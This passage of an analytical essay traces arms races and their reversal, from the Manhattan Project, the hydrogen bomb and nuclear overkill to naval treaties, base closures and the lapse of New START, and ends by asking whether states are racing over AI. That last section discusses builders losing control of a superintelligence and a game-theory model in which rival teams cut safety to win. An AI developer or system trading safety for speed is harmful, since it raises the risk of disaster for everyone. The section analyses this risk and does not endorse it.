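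Germany was giving up the attempt at about the same time. According to the historian Mark Walker, German Army Ordnance judged in late 1941 that the research could not affect the outcome of the war and handed it to a civilian agency. In June 1942 Werner Heisenberg, the project's leading physicist, told the armaments minister, Albert Speer, that he was sceptical, and Germany abandoned the idea of a bomb, according to the Max Planck Society's *German nuclear scientists express doubts about the feasibility of an atomic bomb*. The Nuclear Museum also dates the end of significant work to that month, but Walker describes research on reactors and isotopes that continued with Speer's support. Heisenberg's colleagues needed their research to look important, because otherwise the army might send them to the front. Heisenberg had won Speer's support partly by arguing that the Americans were probably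 working on the same thing, so physicists in each country were using the other's programme to justify their own.

The Allies discovered their mistake gradually. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, replied in January 1944 that he could not treat this as final until someone had explained away every report to the contrary, a standard that was nearly impossible to meet. In February Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told a few congressmen that the United States was probably in a race with the enemy, and by June he was describing the race in the past tense. In November scientists following the Allied armies through Europe found evidence that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon.

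Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, then asked to leave and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. Nobody else at Los Alamos did the same. *Rotblat Account*, an extract from an article he published in 1985, lists the reasons other scientists gave him for staying. The most common was curiosity about whether their calculations were right. Others hoped the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan. Some agreed that the project should have stopped but feared for their careers. Rotblat thought these scientists were a minority, and that most were content to let others decide how to use their work. The head of intelligence at Los Alamos told him not to discuss his reasons for leaving with anyone, so his colleagues never heard them from him.

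Richard Feynman, a young physicist at Los Alamos, had also joined because of Germany. In *The Pleasure of Finding Things Out*, a 1981 interview, he called it immoral that he had forgotten his reason for starting. When Germany surrendered, it did not occur to him to reconsider. "I simply didn't think, okay?" he told the interviewer. His account is more credible than most memoirs of weapons work because he does not claim to have had doubts at the time.

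Szilard did reconsider, and on 17 July 1945 he and 69 colleagues in Chicago petitioned President Truman, saying that Germany's defeat had removed the danger they had worked to meet. *A Petition to the President of the United States* (Szilard, 1945) asked Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them, but it did not ask him to stop making bombs. Neither Truman nor Stimson saw it before the attack on Hiroshima, according to the museum page *Szilard Petition*. Officials later listed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", with the dates many of them left the project, which suggests that someone meant to punish them.

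By then the United States had spent nearly $2 billion. It would probably not have started a project of that size in 1942 to attack Japan, whose physicists nobody feared much, so the new purpose does poorly on the persistence test. But most of the money was already spent, so finishing looked cheap, as it does with a half-developed aircraft. The Manhattan Project still fails the preference test, because most of the people working on it wanted to finish it.

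### The hydrogen bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. American intelligence had considered mid-1953 the most likely date, and the CIA still repeated that forecast three weeks after the test. Several scientists and politicians proposed responding by building the "Super", or hydrogen bomb, in which an atomic bomb ignites hydrogen fuel. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made American nuclear weapons, estimated that one such bomb would obliterate at least 100 square miles (memorandum in *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949, National Security Affairs*).

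The commission consulted its scientific advisers, chaired by J. Robert Oppenheimer, the wartime director of Los Alamos. The General Advisory Committee (1949) explained that the hydrogen bomb had no natural size limit, because its fuel was cheap and a designer could keep adding more. The advisers thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of succeeding within five years, but all eight members present opposed an all-out programme.

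The members disagreed about how binding the refusal should be. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted an unconditional commitment never to build the weapon, which they said might become "a weapon of genocide". They argued that if the Soviets built and used one, the United States could retaliate about as effectively with its large stock of atomic bombs. Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi proposed inviting other countries to join a pledge not to develop it. They thought the pledge could work even without inspectors, because other countries would probably detect the tests that a violator would have to carry out. Detecting a test would have exposed the violation before it gave the violator an advantage.

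The same report, by the most senior scientific opponents of the hydrogen bomb, asked for more atomic weapons. The committee said it was not satisfied with the production of uranium and plutonium, wanted studies of new plants however expensive they might be, and called for more work on atomic weapons for the battlefield. The committee's case against the hydrogen bomb depended on having plenty of atomic bombs.

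According to the encyclopedia entry *H-Bomb, Decision to Build*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff replied that the Soviets would not hesitate to build a hydrogen bomb and might see American restraint as weakness. Senator Brien McMahon pressed Truman for a crash programme. Truman complained that the military establishment was "blitzing" him into it, although History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* finds little sign that he ever doubted what he would decide.

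On 31 January 1950, Truman announced in *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (1950) that work on all forms of atomic weapons would continue until there was a satisfactory plan for international control. He was more cautious in his letter to the commission's chairman that day, held in the *Papers of Harry S Truman, President's Secretary's Files*. There he asked the commission to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was technically feasible, and left the scale and pace of the work to the commission and the Defense Department. His advisers had warned that nobody could settle the question of feasibility without building a bomb and exploding it, so the study he ordered would require most of the work of making a weapon, even though he had formally postponed the main decision. By 1952, Foster was asking on behalf of the Defense Department, in *Intensification of the Thermonuclear Weapons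 Program*, for the effort to be reexamined, citing significant recent technical developments.

The most important of those developments came in 1951, when Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a much better design. At a hearing on his security clearance in 1954, Oppenheimer said that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that". This left the military, political and human problem of what to do with the weapon once the country had it, he explained. The design's technical appeal probably weakened his moral objections, although the remark is often quoted as proof that it removed them. His objections may never have been as firm as those in the committee's report. About a week before the committee met, he had written to a fellow member that it would be folly to oppose exploring the weapon.

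American officials were right to believe they were in a race for the hydrogen bomb. Soviet physicists had begun work on one before Truman's announcement. They tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in 1953 and a full two-stage design in 1955, although Oppenheimer's committee had thought it far from certain that they would succeed within a decade. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design both, later wrote that Stalin would have seen American restraint as a trick or a sign of weakness.

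The physicist Herbert York, a former director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, nevertheless concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the committee had been basically right. In 1952 the United States tested an ordinary fission bomb of 500 kilotons, more than 30 times as powerful as the one used on Hiroshima. With weapons like that, it could have waited to see what the Soviets did and still been able to retaliate. York and Sakharov could both be right, because Stalin might have gone ahead alone and still gained very little. The decision was state policy, since Truman, the Joint Chiefs and the leading members of Congress wanted the bomb, and the scientists who opposed it could only advise.

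### The bomber gap and the missile gap

In the mid-1950s American intelligence forecast that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of heavy bombers within a few years, and Air Force supporters in Congress warned of a "bomber gap". The Soviet Union had about 30 M-4 heavy bombers in 1956 and built only 93 in all. These bombers lacked the range to attack most of the United States and return. The American bomber force grew to more than 2,500, though many were medium bombers the Air Force had ordered before the scare.

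The fear of missiles was stronger. The Soviets tested an intercontinental missile in August 1957 and launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, that October. A month later the Gaither Report, by a panel of outside experts, warned President Eisenhower that by 1959 Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. It recommended increasing the planned first force of intercontinental missiles from 80 to 600 and spending about $25 billion on fallout shelters. The Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviets would have several hundred missiles by 1960 or 1961.

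Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, spent the summer of 1958 at RAND, a research organisation in California that worked mainly for the Air Force. He worked 70 hours a week, and remembered colleagues working at all hours only on how to stop a Soviet surprise attack from destroying the American bombers. He and Alain Enthoven, the two youngest people in the department, didn't join the generous pension plan because neither expected to live long enough to collect. They believed that they understood the danger better than the generals, Congress or the president did. An analyst with access to secret estimates could easily discount outsiders who doubted them, and almost everyone at RAND with whom he could discuss the estimates had read the same ones.

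In September 1961 a new intelligence estimate, which drew on satellite photographs, ended the scare. According to Ellsberg, it put the Soviet force at four intercontinental missiles, all at one site, against about 40 American ones. The declassified text gives a range of 10 to 25 Soviet launchers. Either figure was far too small to disarm the United States. Ellsberg concluded that if the Soviets had wanted to be able to win with a surprise attack, they would have built the missiles in those years, and they had chosen not to. Nikita Khrushchev had been bluffing when he boasted of turning out missiles like sausages.

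McNamara settled on 1,000 Minuteman missiles, far fewer than the Air Force wanted. The journalist David Halberstam reported that some White House advisers thought 450 would be enough. McNamara agreed, but said 950 was the smallest number he could take to Congress without being "murdered".

### Did a mistaken belief in a race speed things up?

Haydn Belfield, a researcher on catastrophic risks, wrote about the Manhattan Project and the missile gap with artificial intelligence in mind, and he sees the same mistake in both. He argues that clever and well-meaning experts pressed for a sprint because they believed they were racing a totalitarian enemy, but the enemy was not sprinting. Their main achievement was to bring dangerous weapons forward, he suggests by perhaps ten years in the first case and five in the second. The Soviets would have had no American secrets to steal if the Americans had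 not built the bomb. Without the belief in a missile gap, it might have been longer before presidents had only minutes to decide how to answer a warning of attack.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* makes the case more briefly, and concedes that the atomic scientists were "surely right" to press for a sprint in 1942, given how little they knew. That seems correct, since even a modest chance that Hitler would be the only leader with atomic bombs justified a great deal of expense. The later regrets of Einstein and others do not show that they had reasoned badly. The stronger criticism is that the programme continued unchanged in 1944 despite new evidence.

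American intelligence also underestimated the Soviets. It expected their first atomic bomb about four years later than it came, and Oppenheimer's committee worried too little about their hydrogen bomb. The forecasts that Wohlstetter collected were mostly too low, but they begin in 1962, just after the missile gap turned out not to exist, so analysts embarrassed by predicting too many missiles may have overcorrected. Doubting every claim about a rival would have failed about as often as believing every claim, so Belfield's best advice is to spend heavily on finding out what rivals are doing.

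Any estimate of how much time the sprints saved is a guess. Ten years seems a high estimate for the atomic bomb, because a British committee had concluded by 1941 that a bomb was practical, and after the war any industrial country with good physicists could have tried to build one. But the Manhattan Project took 0.4% of American national income in its peak year, and a peacetime Congress might well have refused to spend that much.

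The case for a five-year difference is weaker for missiles. The Air Force had given its Atlas missile top priority by 1955, after lighter hydrogen warheads made such missiles practical and two years before Sputnik and the Gaither Report. Fear of a Soviet missile played some part in that decision, but the Soviets were in fact developing one. Eisenhower turned down most of the proposed shelters and some of the proposed missiles. Belief in a missile gap probably did more to increase the number of missiles than to speed up the first one, and McNamara confirmed the large number after that belief had faded.

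### Ten whacks at each target

Nuclear planners also created a demand for weapons that had little to do with estimates of Soviet missiles. *The Origins of Overkill* (David Alan Rosenberg, 1983), the standard history, describes how the target lists and the stockpile grew together under the Strategic Air Command, which operated the Air Force's long-range bombers. As better intelligence revealed more Soviet airfields, factories and headquarters, planners asked for weapons to destroy them. Once those weapons existed, planners could add targets that had not previously been worth a bomb. From 1951 to 1955 the command did not submit its yearly war plans to the Joint Chiefs for review.

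| | American warheads | Soviet warheads (estimated) |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0 |
| 1950 | 299 | 5 |
| 1955 | 2,422 | 200 |
| 1960 | 18,638 | 1,600 |
| 1965 | 31,139 | 6,100 |

The government has since declassified the American figures. The total grew nearly eightfold in the second half of the 1950s, mainly because plants that Truman had approved between 1949 and 1952, around the time of the Soviet test and the Korean War, had come into full production. The growth was also deliberate policy, because Eisenhower thought nuclear weapons were a cheaper defence than large armies. Rosenberg told a later Navy colloquium that the West came to rely on them against Soviet conventional forces as well as nuclear ones. Thousands of the warheads were for use on battlefields or for shooting down aircraft. Comparing the two countries' stockpiles therefore leaves out some of the American one's purposes.

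The policy of relying on nuclear weapons did not determine how many were needed for each target. Suppose there are 1,000 targets, and each weapon has a 70% chance of reaching and destroying its target.

| Weapons on each target | Chance of destroying it | Total weapons | Targets destroyed, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 1,000 | 700 |
| 2 | 91% | 2,000 | 910 |
| 3 | 97.3% | 3,000 | 973 |
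| 4 | 99.2% | 4,000 | 992 |

The first thousand weapons destroy 700 targets, and the fourth thousand destroy 19 more. But a planner who doesn't pay for the weapons and will be blamed for any target that survives has no reason to stop at two thousand.

In 1960 Eisenhower tried to impose order on nuclear targeting. The services had been planning separately and often aimed at the same places, so he approved a joint staff to write one target list and one war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan. The head of the Strategic Air Command ran the staff. Rosenberg called the first plan the "institutionalization of overkill". With enough warning, it would have sent about 3,400 weapons against about 1,060 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and countries allied with them.

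Some of the excess arose because planners left fire out of their damage estimates. *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms* (Burr, 2004) introduces declassified documents on the subject and draws on the research of Lynn Eden, a historian at Stanford. A nuclear explosion crushes buildings with its blast and also sets fires over a much larger area. Eden estimates, conservatively, that fire doubles the damage from a modern nuclear weapon. Air Force planners counted only blast because they had learned to predict it well and thought fire depended on too many unpredictable conditions. At a test in 1953, engineers fireproofed a house so they could measure the blast more cleanly. As with Draper's laboratory and missile accuracy, the specialists concentrated on what they knew how to measure. If each weapon does twice the damage the plan assumes, a planner trying to devastate a given area will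 ask for about twice as many weapons as he needs.

Several senior people noticed this. In 1957 an official at the Atomic Energy Commission described a Pentagon study which had found that smaller weapons would be enough if planners counted all their effects. He wrote that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. When the joint plan appeared, Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, thought that ignoring fire and radiation might be inflating the demand for weapons. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the Navy, pointed out that even the ruined buildings at Hiroshima would not have met the plan's standard of damage. Burke had an interest in a plan that needed fewer weapons, because it would have favoured the Navy's new missile submarines over Air Force bombers.

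Eisenhower's science adviser, George Kistiakowsky, visited the planners in November 1960 and reported "unnecessary and undesirable overkill". Eisenhower told an aide that the briefing had "frightened the devil out of me". He wondered whether the Air Force might strike each target once instead of ten times. He had less than two months left in office and did not change the plan. The following June the joint staff restated its view that firestorms "may or may not occur". In the 1980s physicists working for the Pentagon found a way to predict fire damage, but in the early 1990s the joint staff's deputy director, an admiral, cancelled the research.

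### What would accurate information have changed?

If the Americans had known in 1942 that Germany was not trying to build a bomb, they would probably have spent less and built their own later. Mistaken intelligence was therefore a real cause of the wartime effort. It mattered less in the missile gap, because Eisenhower already suspected that the gap did not exist. High-altitude spy planes had found no sign of a large Soviet missile force, and the Army and the Navy thought the Air Force's forecasts were too high. The decision to build the hydrogen bomb did not rest on a mistake of this kind. The planners of 1960 made an important mistake about the effects of their own bombs, which they could have corrected without spying.

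Once officials had the right information, it changed much less than it should have. The bomb project did not slow down in late 1944, and neither did missile production in late 1961, so something other than bad information kept both going.

Secrecy made errors last longer. Eisenhower could not publish what the spy planes had photographed without revealing the flights, so John F. Kennedy could campaign on the missile gap in 1960. The order that kept Rotblat silent, and Truman's order against further official comment on the hydrogen bomb, also kept people who had doubts from learning of others who might have shared them. But secrecy cannot explain what presidents did, because Truman had the advisory committee's report and Eisenhower had Kistiakowsky's.

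Rivalry between the services explains much of the build-up in the 1950s, but very little of what happened in 1945. The Air Force stood to gain most from a missile gap and forecast the largest one. The Army and the Navy were right to doubt the forecast, but they also had a financial interest in doing so, since Air Force missiles would have taken money from them. Rivalry also helps explain the war plan, because Eisenhower tried to reduce duplication by giving control of the targets to the Air Force, which had the most bombers.

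The reluctance to reopen a settled question is harder to prove, because people seldom record their failure to reconsider something. Feynman's admission is the clearest evidence, and the reasons Rotblat collected support it. Scientists who had organised their lives around solving a problem rarely asked whether it still needed solving. Officials were often deterred by the difficulty of changing course. McNamara apparently did reconsider the number of missiles, but decided that the smaller number was not worth a fight with Congress.

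Overkill comes closer to escape from control than anything in the Soviet case. President Eisenhower, his defence secretary, his science adviser and the head of the Navy all thought that the war plan demanded too much, and the stockpile was still growing five years later. But the Air Force commanders who wrote the plan believed in it, and on the exit test, Eisenhower had power he didn't use. He could have ordered a smaller target list at any time in his eight years in office. That would have meant a public quarrel with the Air Force, but as a former five-star general he was unusually well placed to win it.

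## What has stopped or reversed an arms build-up?

Eisenhower left office without cutting the war plan that had frightened him, but later leaders cut nuclear forces substantially. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues estimate in their regularly updated *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (2025) that the number of warheads worldwide fell from a peak of about 70,300 in 1986 to 12,187 at the beginning of 2026. Most of the reduction happened in the 1990s, although officials like to credit recent treaties. World military spending also fell by roughly a third in the ten years after 1988.

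Governments can therefore shrink an arms industry, but some reductions were much harder than others. Some took only a president's order, while others required rivals to agree to binding limits or legislators to restrict their own choices.

### Limits agreed with a rival

Germany's defeat in 1918 removed the fleet that Britain had been building against. Yet by 1921 Britain, the United States and Japan were in a new race to build capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers), according to The National Interest's *The Washington Conference 100 Years Later*. On 12 November 1921 Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, opened a conference in Washington by naming the ships he wanted each navy to scrap (U.S. Naval Institute). He proposed that the three countries build no capital ships for ten years, scrap those under construction, and fix their fleets' tonnage in the ratio 10:10:6,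 with Japan's the smallest (1914-1918-online). The US Navy's General Board had wanted a much larger fleet, but Congress was reluctant to pay for one.

Leading Japanese naval officers objected as well. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister and himself an admiral, overruled them because the Americans would also have to shrink their fleet, making it less of a threat to Japan (National WWII Museum, *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*). The United States and Britain also promised not to strengthen most of their bases in the western Pacific. According to one assessment quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2012), this left Japan with "unchallengeable control in East Asian waters".

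Under the treaty of February 1922, the United States gave up 30 existing or planned capital ships, Britain 23 and Japan 17, according to *Washington Naval Treaty*. There were no inspectors, but each government told the others when it started a replacement ship and how large it would be. A battleship took about three years to build, in a yard that foreign attachés could watch. Cruisers were easier to misreport, and several Japanese and Italian ones exceeded the agreed size.

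Another treaty in 1930 extended the limits to smaller warships. But Katō had died in 1923, and officers who resented the ratio gradually took over the Japanese navy. Japan renounced the 1922 treaty on 29 December 1934, as EBSCO's *Japan Renounces Disarmament Treaties* records, and the limits ended two years later.

The naval race nearly passes the three tests of escape. All three governments preferred smaller fleets, none would stop building alone, and the enemy that had justified much of the building was gone. The treaty stopped the race for about fifteen years by binding all three governments at once.

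Missile defence took longer to settle. In June 1967 McNamara explained to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, why it was destabilising, and the National Security Archive describes Kosygin as bemused. Two years later the US Senate came within one vote of stopping the Safeguard system. By 1972 Soviet leaders had accepted McNamara's argument, and in May of that year Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It limited each country to two defended sites, with 100 interceptors at each, and a 1974 protocol reduced this to one site. Senator Henry Jackson attacked an accompanying agreement that let the Soviets keep more offensive missiles than the United States, but the Senate approved the ABM Treaty by 88 votes to 2.

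The United States and the Soviet Union used satellites to check each other's compliance with the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and both promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. In 1983 American satellites found a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar.

The United States finished its one missile-defence site, in North Dakota, in October 1975. The House of Representatives voted to close it the next day, and it shut within months, after about $6 billion of spending. Congress could thus drop an expensive new weapon once there was little military case for it. But American leaders still wanted missile defence, though the threats they cited changed. Earlier presidents had cited China and the Soviet Union, while President George W. Bush cited countries such as North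 Korea and Iran when he withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002.

### Weapons that presidents gave up alone

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and destroy its stock, whatever other countries did. His defence secretary, Melvin Laird, had asked for the first thorough review of the programme in some fifteen years. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep the option of using such weapons. But germs act slowly, depend on the wind and can spread to friendly troops, and a successful American programme would have shown poorer countries how to acquire a cheap weapon of mass destruction. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would never use germs and would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

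The Army destroyed the stock between 1971 and 1973. Part of its main laboratory, at Fort Detrick in Maryland, became a cancer research centre, and some of its buildings in Arkansas became a centre for toxicology. No outsider checked any of this. In 1975 a Senate investigation revealed that someone at the CIA had kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison despite the president's order. As far as is known, the United States has otherwise kept to its renunciation, even though the Soviet Union cheated on the treaty that followed.

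This programme had always been under control, and had continued largely because no president had looked at it closely. When one did, he could end it with little harm to himself or to national security.

In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush gave up far more. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had already proposed scrapping nuclear artillery shells, which the Army found a nuisance to guard, but civilian Pentagon officials had rejected the idea. Then a failed coup in Moscow in August raised the question of who would control Soviet nuclear weapons if the country broke up. Within weeks Bush announced that the United States would destroy its nuclear artillery shells and short-range ground-launched missiles, remove short-range nuclear weapons from its ships, and take its bombers off alert. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, announced similar steps eight days later. By some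 estimates, the two countries withdrew as many as 17,000 weapons.

There was no treaty and no inspection. This resembled what Warnke had proposed in 1975, and the Soviet response is what the assurance game predicts when one side reassures the other. But that response is weak evidence that his plan would have worked then, because by 1991 the Soviet government was running out of money and had its own reasons to collect scattered weapons.

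The withdrawals have only partly lasted. Russia still has about 1,800 short-range warheads, which it says are in central storage, and the United States keeps about 100 bombs in Europe. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) reports that the United States is also developing a new nuclear cruise missile for its ships or submarines, and that Russia is preparing sites for nuclear weapons in Belarus.

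### Paying an industry to shrink

American defence spending fell by about a third in real terms between the mid-1980s and the late 1990s, and spending on new weapons fell by about two-thirds. Presidents and Congress made the cuts together over many budgets, so anyone could verify them. In 1993 William Perry, the deputy defence secretary, told defence executives at a dinner that there would soon be far too many defence companies and that the government would not rescue the surplus ones.

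The Pentagon then agreed to pay part of the cost of mergers if it expected to save more through lower prices. Bernie Sanders and other members of Congress called these payments "payoffs for layoffs". More than a million people left defence work during the decade. The mergers let shareholders and managers profit from a shrinking market, which probably weakened their resistance to the cuts. But the mergers also left the government dependent on five large contractors.

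The cuts lasted about a decade. American spending began to rise again in the late 1990s, and rose much faster after the attacks of September 2001. World military spending rose for the eleventh year in a row in 2025, to $2,887 billion, the highest total the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute has recorded (SIPRI, 2026). The United States spent $954 billion, 7.5% less than in 2024, mainly because it approved no new money for military aid to Ukraine. Spending in the rest of the world rose by 9.2%.

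### How Congress closed bases

Military bases posed the same problem as weapons built in important districts. Between 1977 and 1988 the Pentagon closed no major bases, because any member of Congress whose district stood to lose one could delay the closure and trade votes with colleagues in the same position.

Congress solved this by limiting its own choice. Under a 1990 law, the defence secretary used published criteria to propose a list of bases to close. An independent commission held hearings and could add or remove bases. The president then had to accept or reject the whole list. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless both houses of Congress voted within 45 days to reject it, and he could veto that vote.

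Suppose 300 of the 435 members of the House each protect a base that costs the average taxpayer $3 a year, and a proposed list would close 100 of those bases. If the House votes on one base at a time, the 100 members affected can agree to support one another. They then need only 118 more votes for a majority, and can seek them from members who fear their own bases will be next. If the House votes once on the whole list, the other 335 members lose nothing in their own districts, and the average taxpayer saves $300 a year. A member whose base is on the list can still vote against the list and tell voters so.

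Congress let every list of base closures under this procedure take effect. In 2005 the House voted 324 to 85 against rejecting that year's list. Across five rounds from 1988 to 2005, the Pentagon closed more than 350 installations, large and small, and it claims to save about $12 billion a year as a result. Grants helped towns reuse the land.

The method depended on members trusting the list. In 1995 President Clinton arranged for private contractors to keep jobs at two large maintenance depots in California and Texas, and his opponents accused him of seeking votes. The next round did not come until 2005, and it cost $35 billion to carry out instead of the planned $21 billion. Congress has since refused the Pentagon's requests for another.

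Congress has not used this method to cancel weapons. It might have worked for the Abrams tank upgrades, which the Army did not want. It would have done less to reduce the overkill in the 1960 war plan, because the Air Force wanted those weapons and would not have put them on a list of weapons to cancel.

### Did the competition just move elsewhere?

Costlow (2022) argues in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary* that arms agreements usually shift competition into areas they leave uncontrolled. The 1922 Washington treaty set no limit on the number of cruisers, destroyers or submarines because the delegates could not agree on one (*Washington Naval Conference*), and the navies soon began competing in large cruisers. The treaty also let the United States and Japan turn some unfinished capital ships into aircraft carriers. Two of Japan's conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part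 in the attack on Pearl Harbor, where American battleships were the main targets.

Still, a 10,000-ton cruiser cost much less than a battleship. American naval spending roughly halved between 1921 and 1923 and stayed near that level for the rest of the decade, although part of the fall came from postwar demobilisation. The Diplomat's *100 Years on From World War I* (2018) argues, fairly, that the treaty managed competition for a time and made war less likely, and that no one should have expected it to survive a large shift in power or technology.

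The 1972 agreements support Costlow's argument better. They limited interceptors and froze the number of missile launchers, but they didn't limit the number of warheads on each missile, and both countries then added thousands of warheads. The United States had begun fitting its missiles with multiple, separately targeted warheads (MIRVs) in 1970. These were meant to overwhelm a large Soviet missile defence. The United States kept installing them after the interceptor limits had ruled out such a defence, partly because they were also useful against Soviet missile silos. This case passes the persistence test more clearly than most others in which a programme outlived its purpose.

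The argument doesn't fit the 1990s, when total spending fell along with the number of weapons. Costlow also says that arms control usually reflects a state's willingness to limit its forces rather than creating that willingness. That seems right, but willingness alone would not have stopped the building of battleships, because each government was willing to stop only if the others did too.

### Which conditions matter?

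Five conditions recur in these cases, but none holds in all five cases. The last row shows the Russian and American nuclear forces at the end of 2026.

| | Leaders with authority over the whole programme | Weapon of doubtful use | Means of checking | Compensation for losers | Rival seems less dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battleships, 1922 | Yes | No | Reports and attachés | Some hulls became carriers | Somewhat |
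| Germ weapons, 1969 | Yes | Yes | None | New work for laboratories | No |
| Missile defence, 1972 | Yes | Yes | Satellites | Little | Somewhat |
| Short-range nuclear weapons, 1991 | Yes | Yes | None agreed | Little needed | Yes |
| American budget cuts, 1990s | Shared with Congress | Some | Public budgets | Merger payments | Yes |
| Long-range nuclear weapons, 2026 | Largely | No | Satellites, but no inspections | None | No |

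Authority helps only if a leader uses it and the next leader agrees. Eisenhower had the authority but did not change the targets, and Japan's restraint weakened after Katō died. Governments give up a weapon more easily when they doubt its usefulness, but doubt is not always enough. At the Washington Conference, the British proposed abolishing submarines, and the French refused because submarines were a cheap weapon for a weaker navy. Governments can also limit a weapon their admirals value highly, as they did with battleships.

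Verification matters most when a country would gain by cheating. Nixon could give up American germ weapons without it because Soviet germ weapons gave the United States no reason to want its own. But the treaty had no inspectors, and it failed to stop the Soviet programme. Governments can use satellites to count missile silos but not to see what a vaccine factory is making. Proposals to pace AI development face a similar difficulty.

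Compensation made closures and mergers easier but did not secure lasting agreement, as the end of the base-closing rounds shows. Rivals could agree to narrow limits without viewing each other as less hostile, but they made the deepest cuts only when the Cold War was ending.

### After New START

The New START treaty, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would keep to the limits. The US State Department judged that Russia might have exceeded them by a small number during parts of 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START on the Brink*. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026. This left strategic nuclear weapons without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*.

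President Putin had offered to keep the limits for another year if the United States did the same, but President Trump declined. Thomas DiNanno, the American official responsible for arms control, told a conference in Geneva that a treaty with only one nuclear power was "simply inappropriate", RFE/RL reported. He was referring mainly to China's absence.

| Early 2026 | Usable warheads | All warheads, including retired ones |
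|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 620 | 620 |
| France | 290 | 370 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 |
| India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea | 510 | 510 |
| World | 9,745 | 12,187 |

The world total of nuclear weapons is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling weapons they had already retired. The number of usable warheads rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). Both countries could also increase their deployed forces fairly quickly by putting more warheads on existing missiles (The Washington Times, 2026).

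Limits are harder to agree on when a third power is involved. If Russia insists on as many warheads as the United States, and the United States insists on as many as Russia and China combined, both demands can be met only if China has none. The United States has not formally demanded parity with the two combined, but DiNanno's objection points in that direction. In 1922 Britain, which had once aimed to match the next two navies combined, accepted equality with one of them, and Japan accepted a lower limit.

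On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), but Xi left out China's usual condition that the United States and Russia make deep cuts before it will negotiate.

That morning Trump told Fox News that a country needs only "about ten" nuclear weapons. He said China had asked whether he would give up 2,000 in return for China stopping its own build-up, and that this was "a hard thing" for him to do. If he meant it, he passes the preference test. He did not explain why it was hard, so it is unclear whether he was more worried about China and Russia or about opposition at home. American business has a lot at stake, since companies that work on nuclear weapons have at least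 $394 billion of outstanding orders worldwide, according to campaigners' figures reported in Defence24's *A race run in the shadows*, and the United States spends more on such weapons than all the other nuclear powers combined.

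## Are states in an arms race over AI?

The United States and China also compete over artificial intelligence. Politicians and journalists often call this an arms race. Scholars are less sure, partly because AI has so many peaceful uses and partly because superintelligence, the prize that would justify an all-out race, does not exist yet. A superintelligence is an AI system that would far exceed humans at nearly every intellectual task. Some strategists think the first state to build one could dominate all the others. Many AI researchers worry that its builders could lose control of it, with ruinous results for everyone.

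### A race that rewards carelessness

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagined several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team is randomly assigned a level of skill and chooses a level of safety. Careful work is slower, so the team with the highest skill minus safety finishes first. The risk of disaster depends only on the winner's safety level. If that level is 70%, the winner's AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

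Suppose two teams each have a skill between 0 and 1, and neither knows its own skill or its rival's. Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. They are so hostile that each also values the other's success at 0.

Both teams start at 100% safety. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%, which adds 0.01 to its average result. The cut also makes disaster one point more likely in the half of cases that the team would have won anyway, which subtracts 0.005. So the team makes the cut, and its rival does the same. Each further cut adds less, because winning with a less safe system is worth less. At 50% safety, a further cut would raise the average result by 0.005 and lower it by the same amount, so both teams stop. The race now ends in disaster half the time, and each team's average result has fallen from 0.5 to 0.25. Both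 would have been better off if something had forced them to stay careful.

The formulas in the model give these chances of disaster for other cases:

| | Nobody knows anyone's skill | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, fully hostile | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, fully hostile | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, half as hostile | 0% | 56% | 42% |
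| Two fully hostile teams, with skill twice as important | 0% | 33% | 42% |

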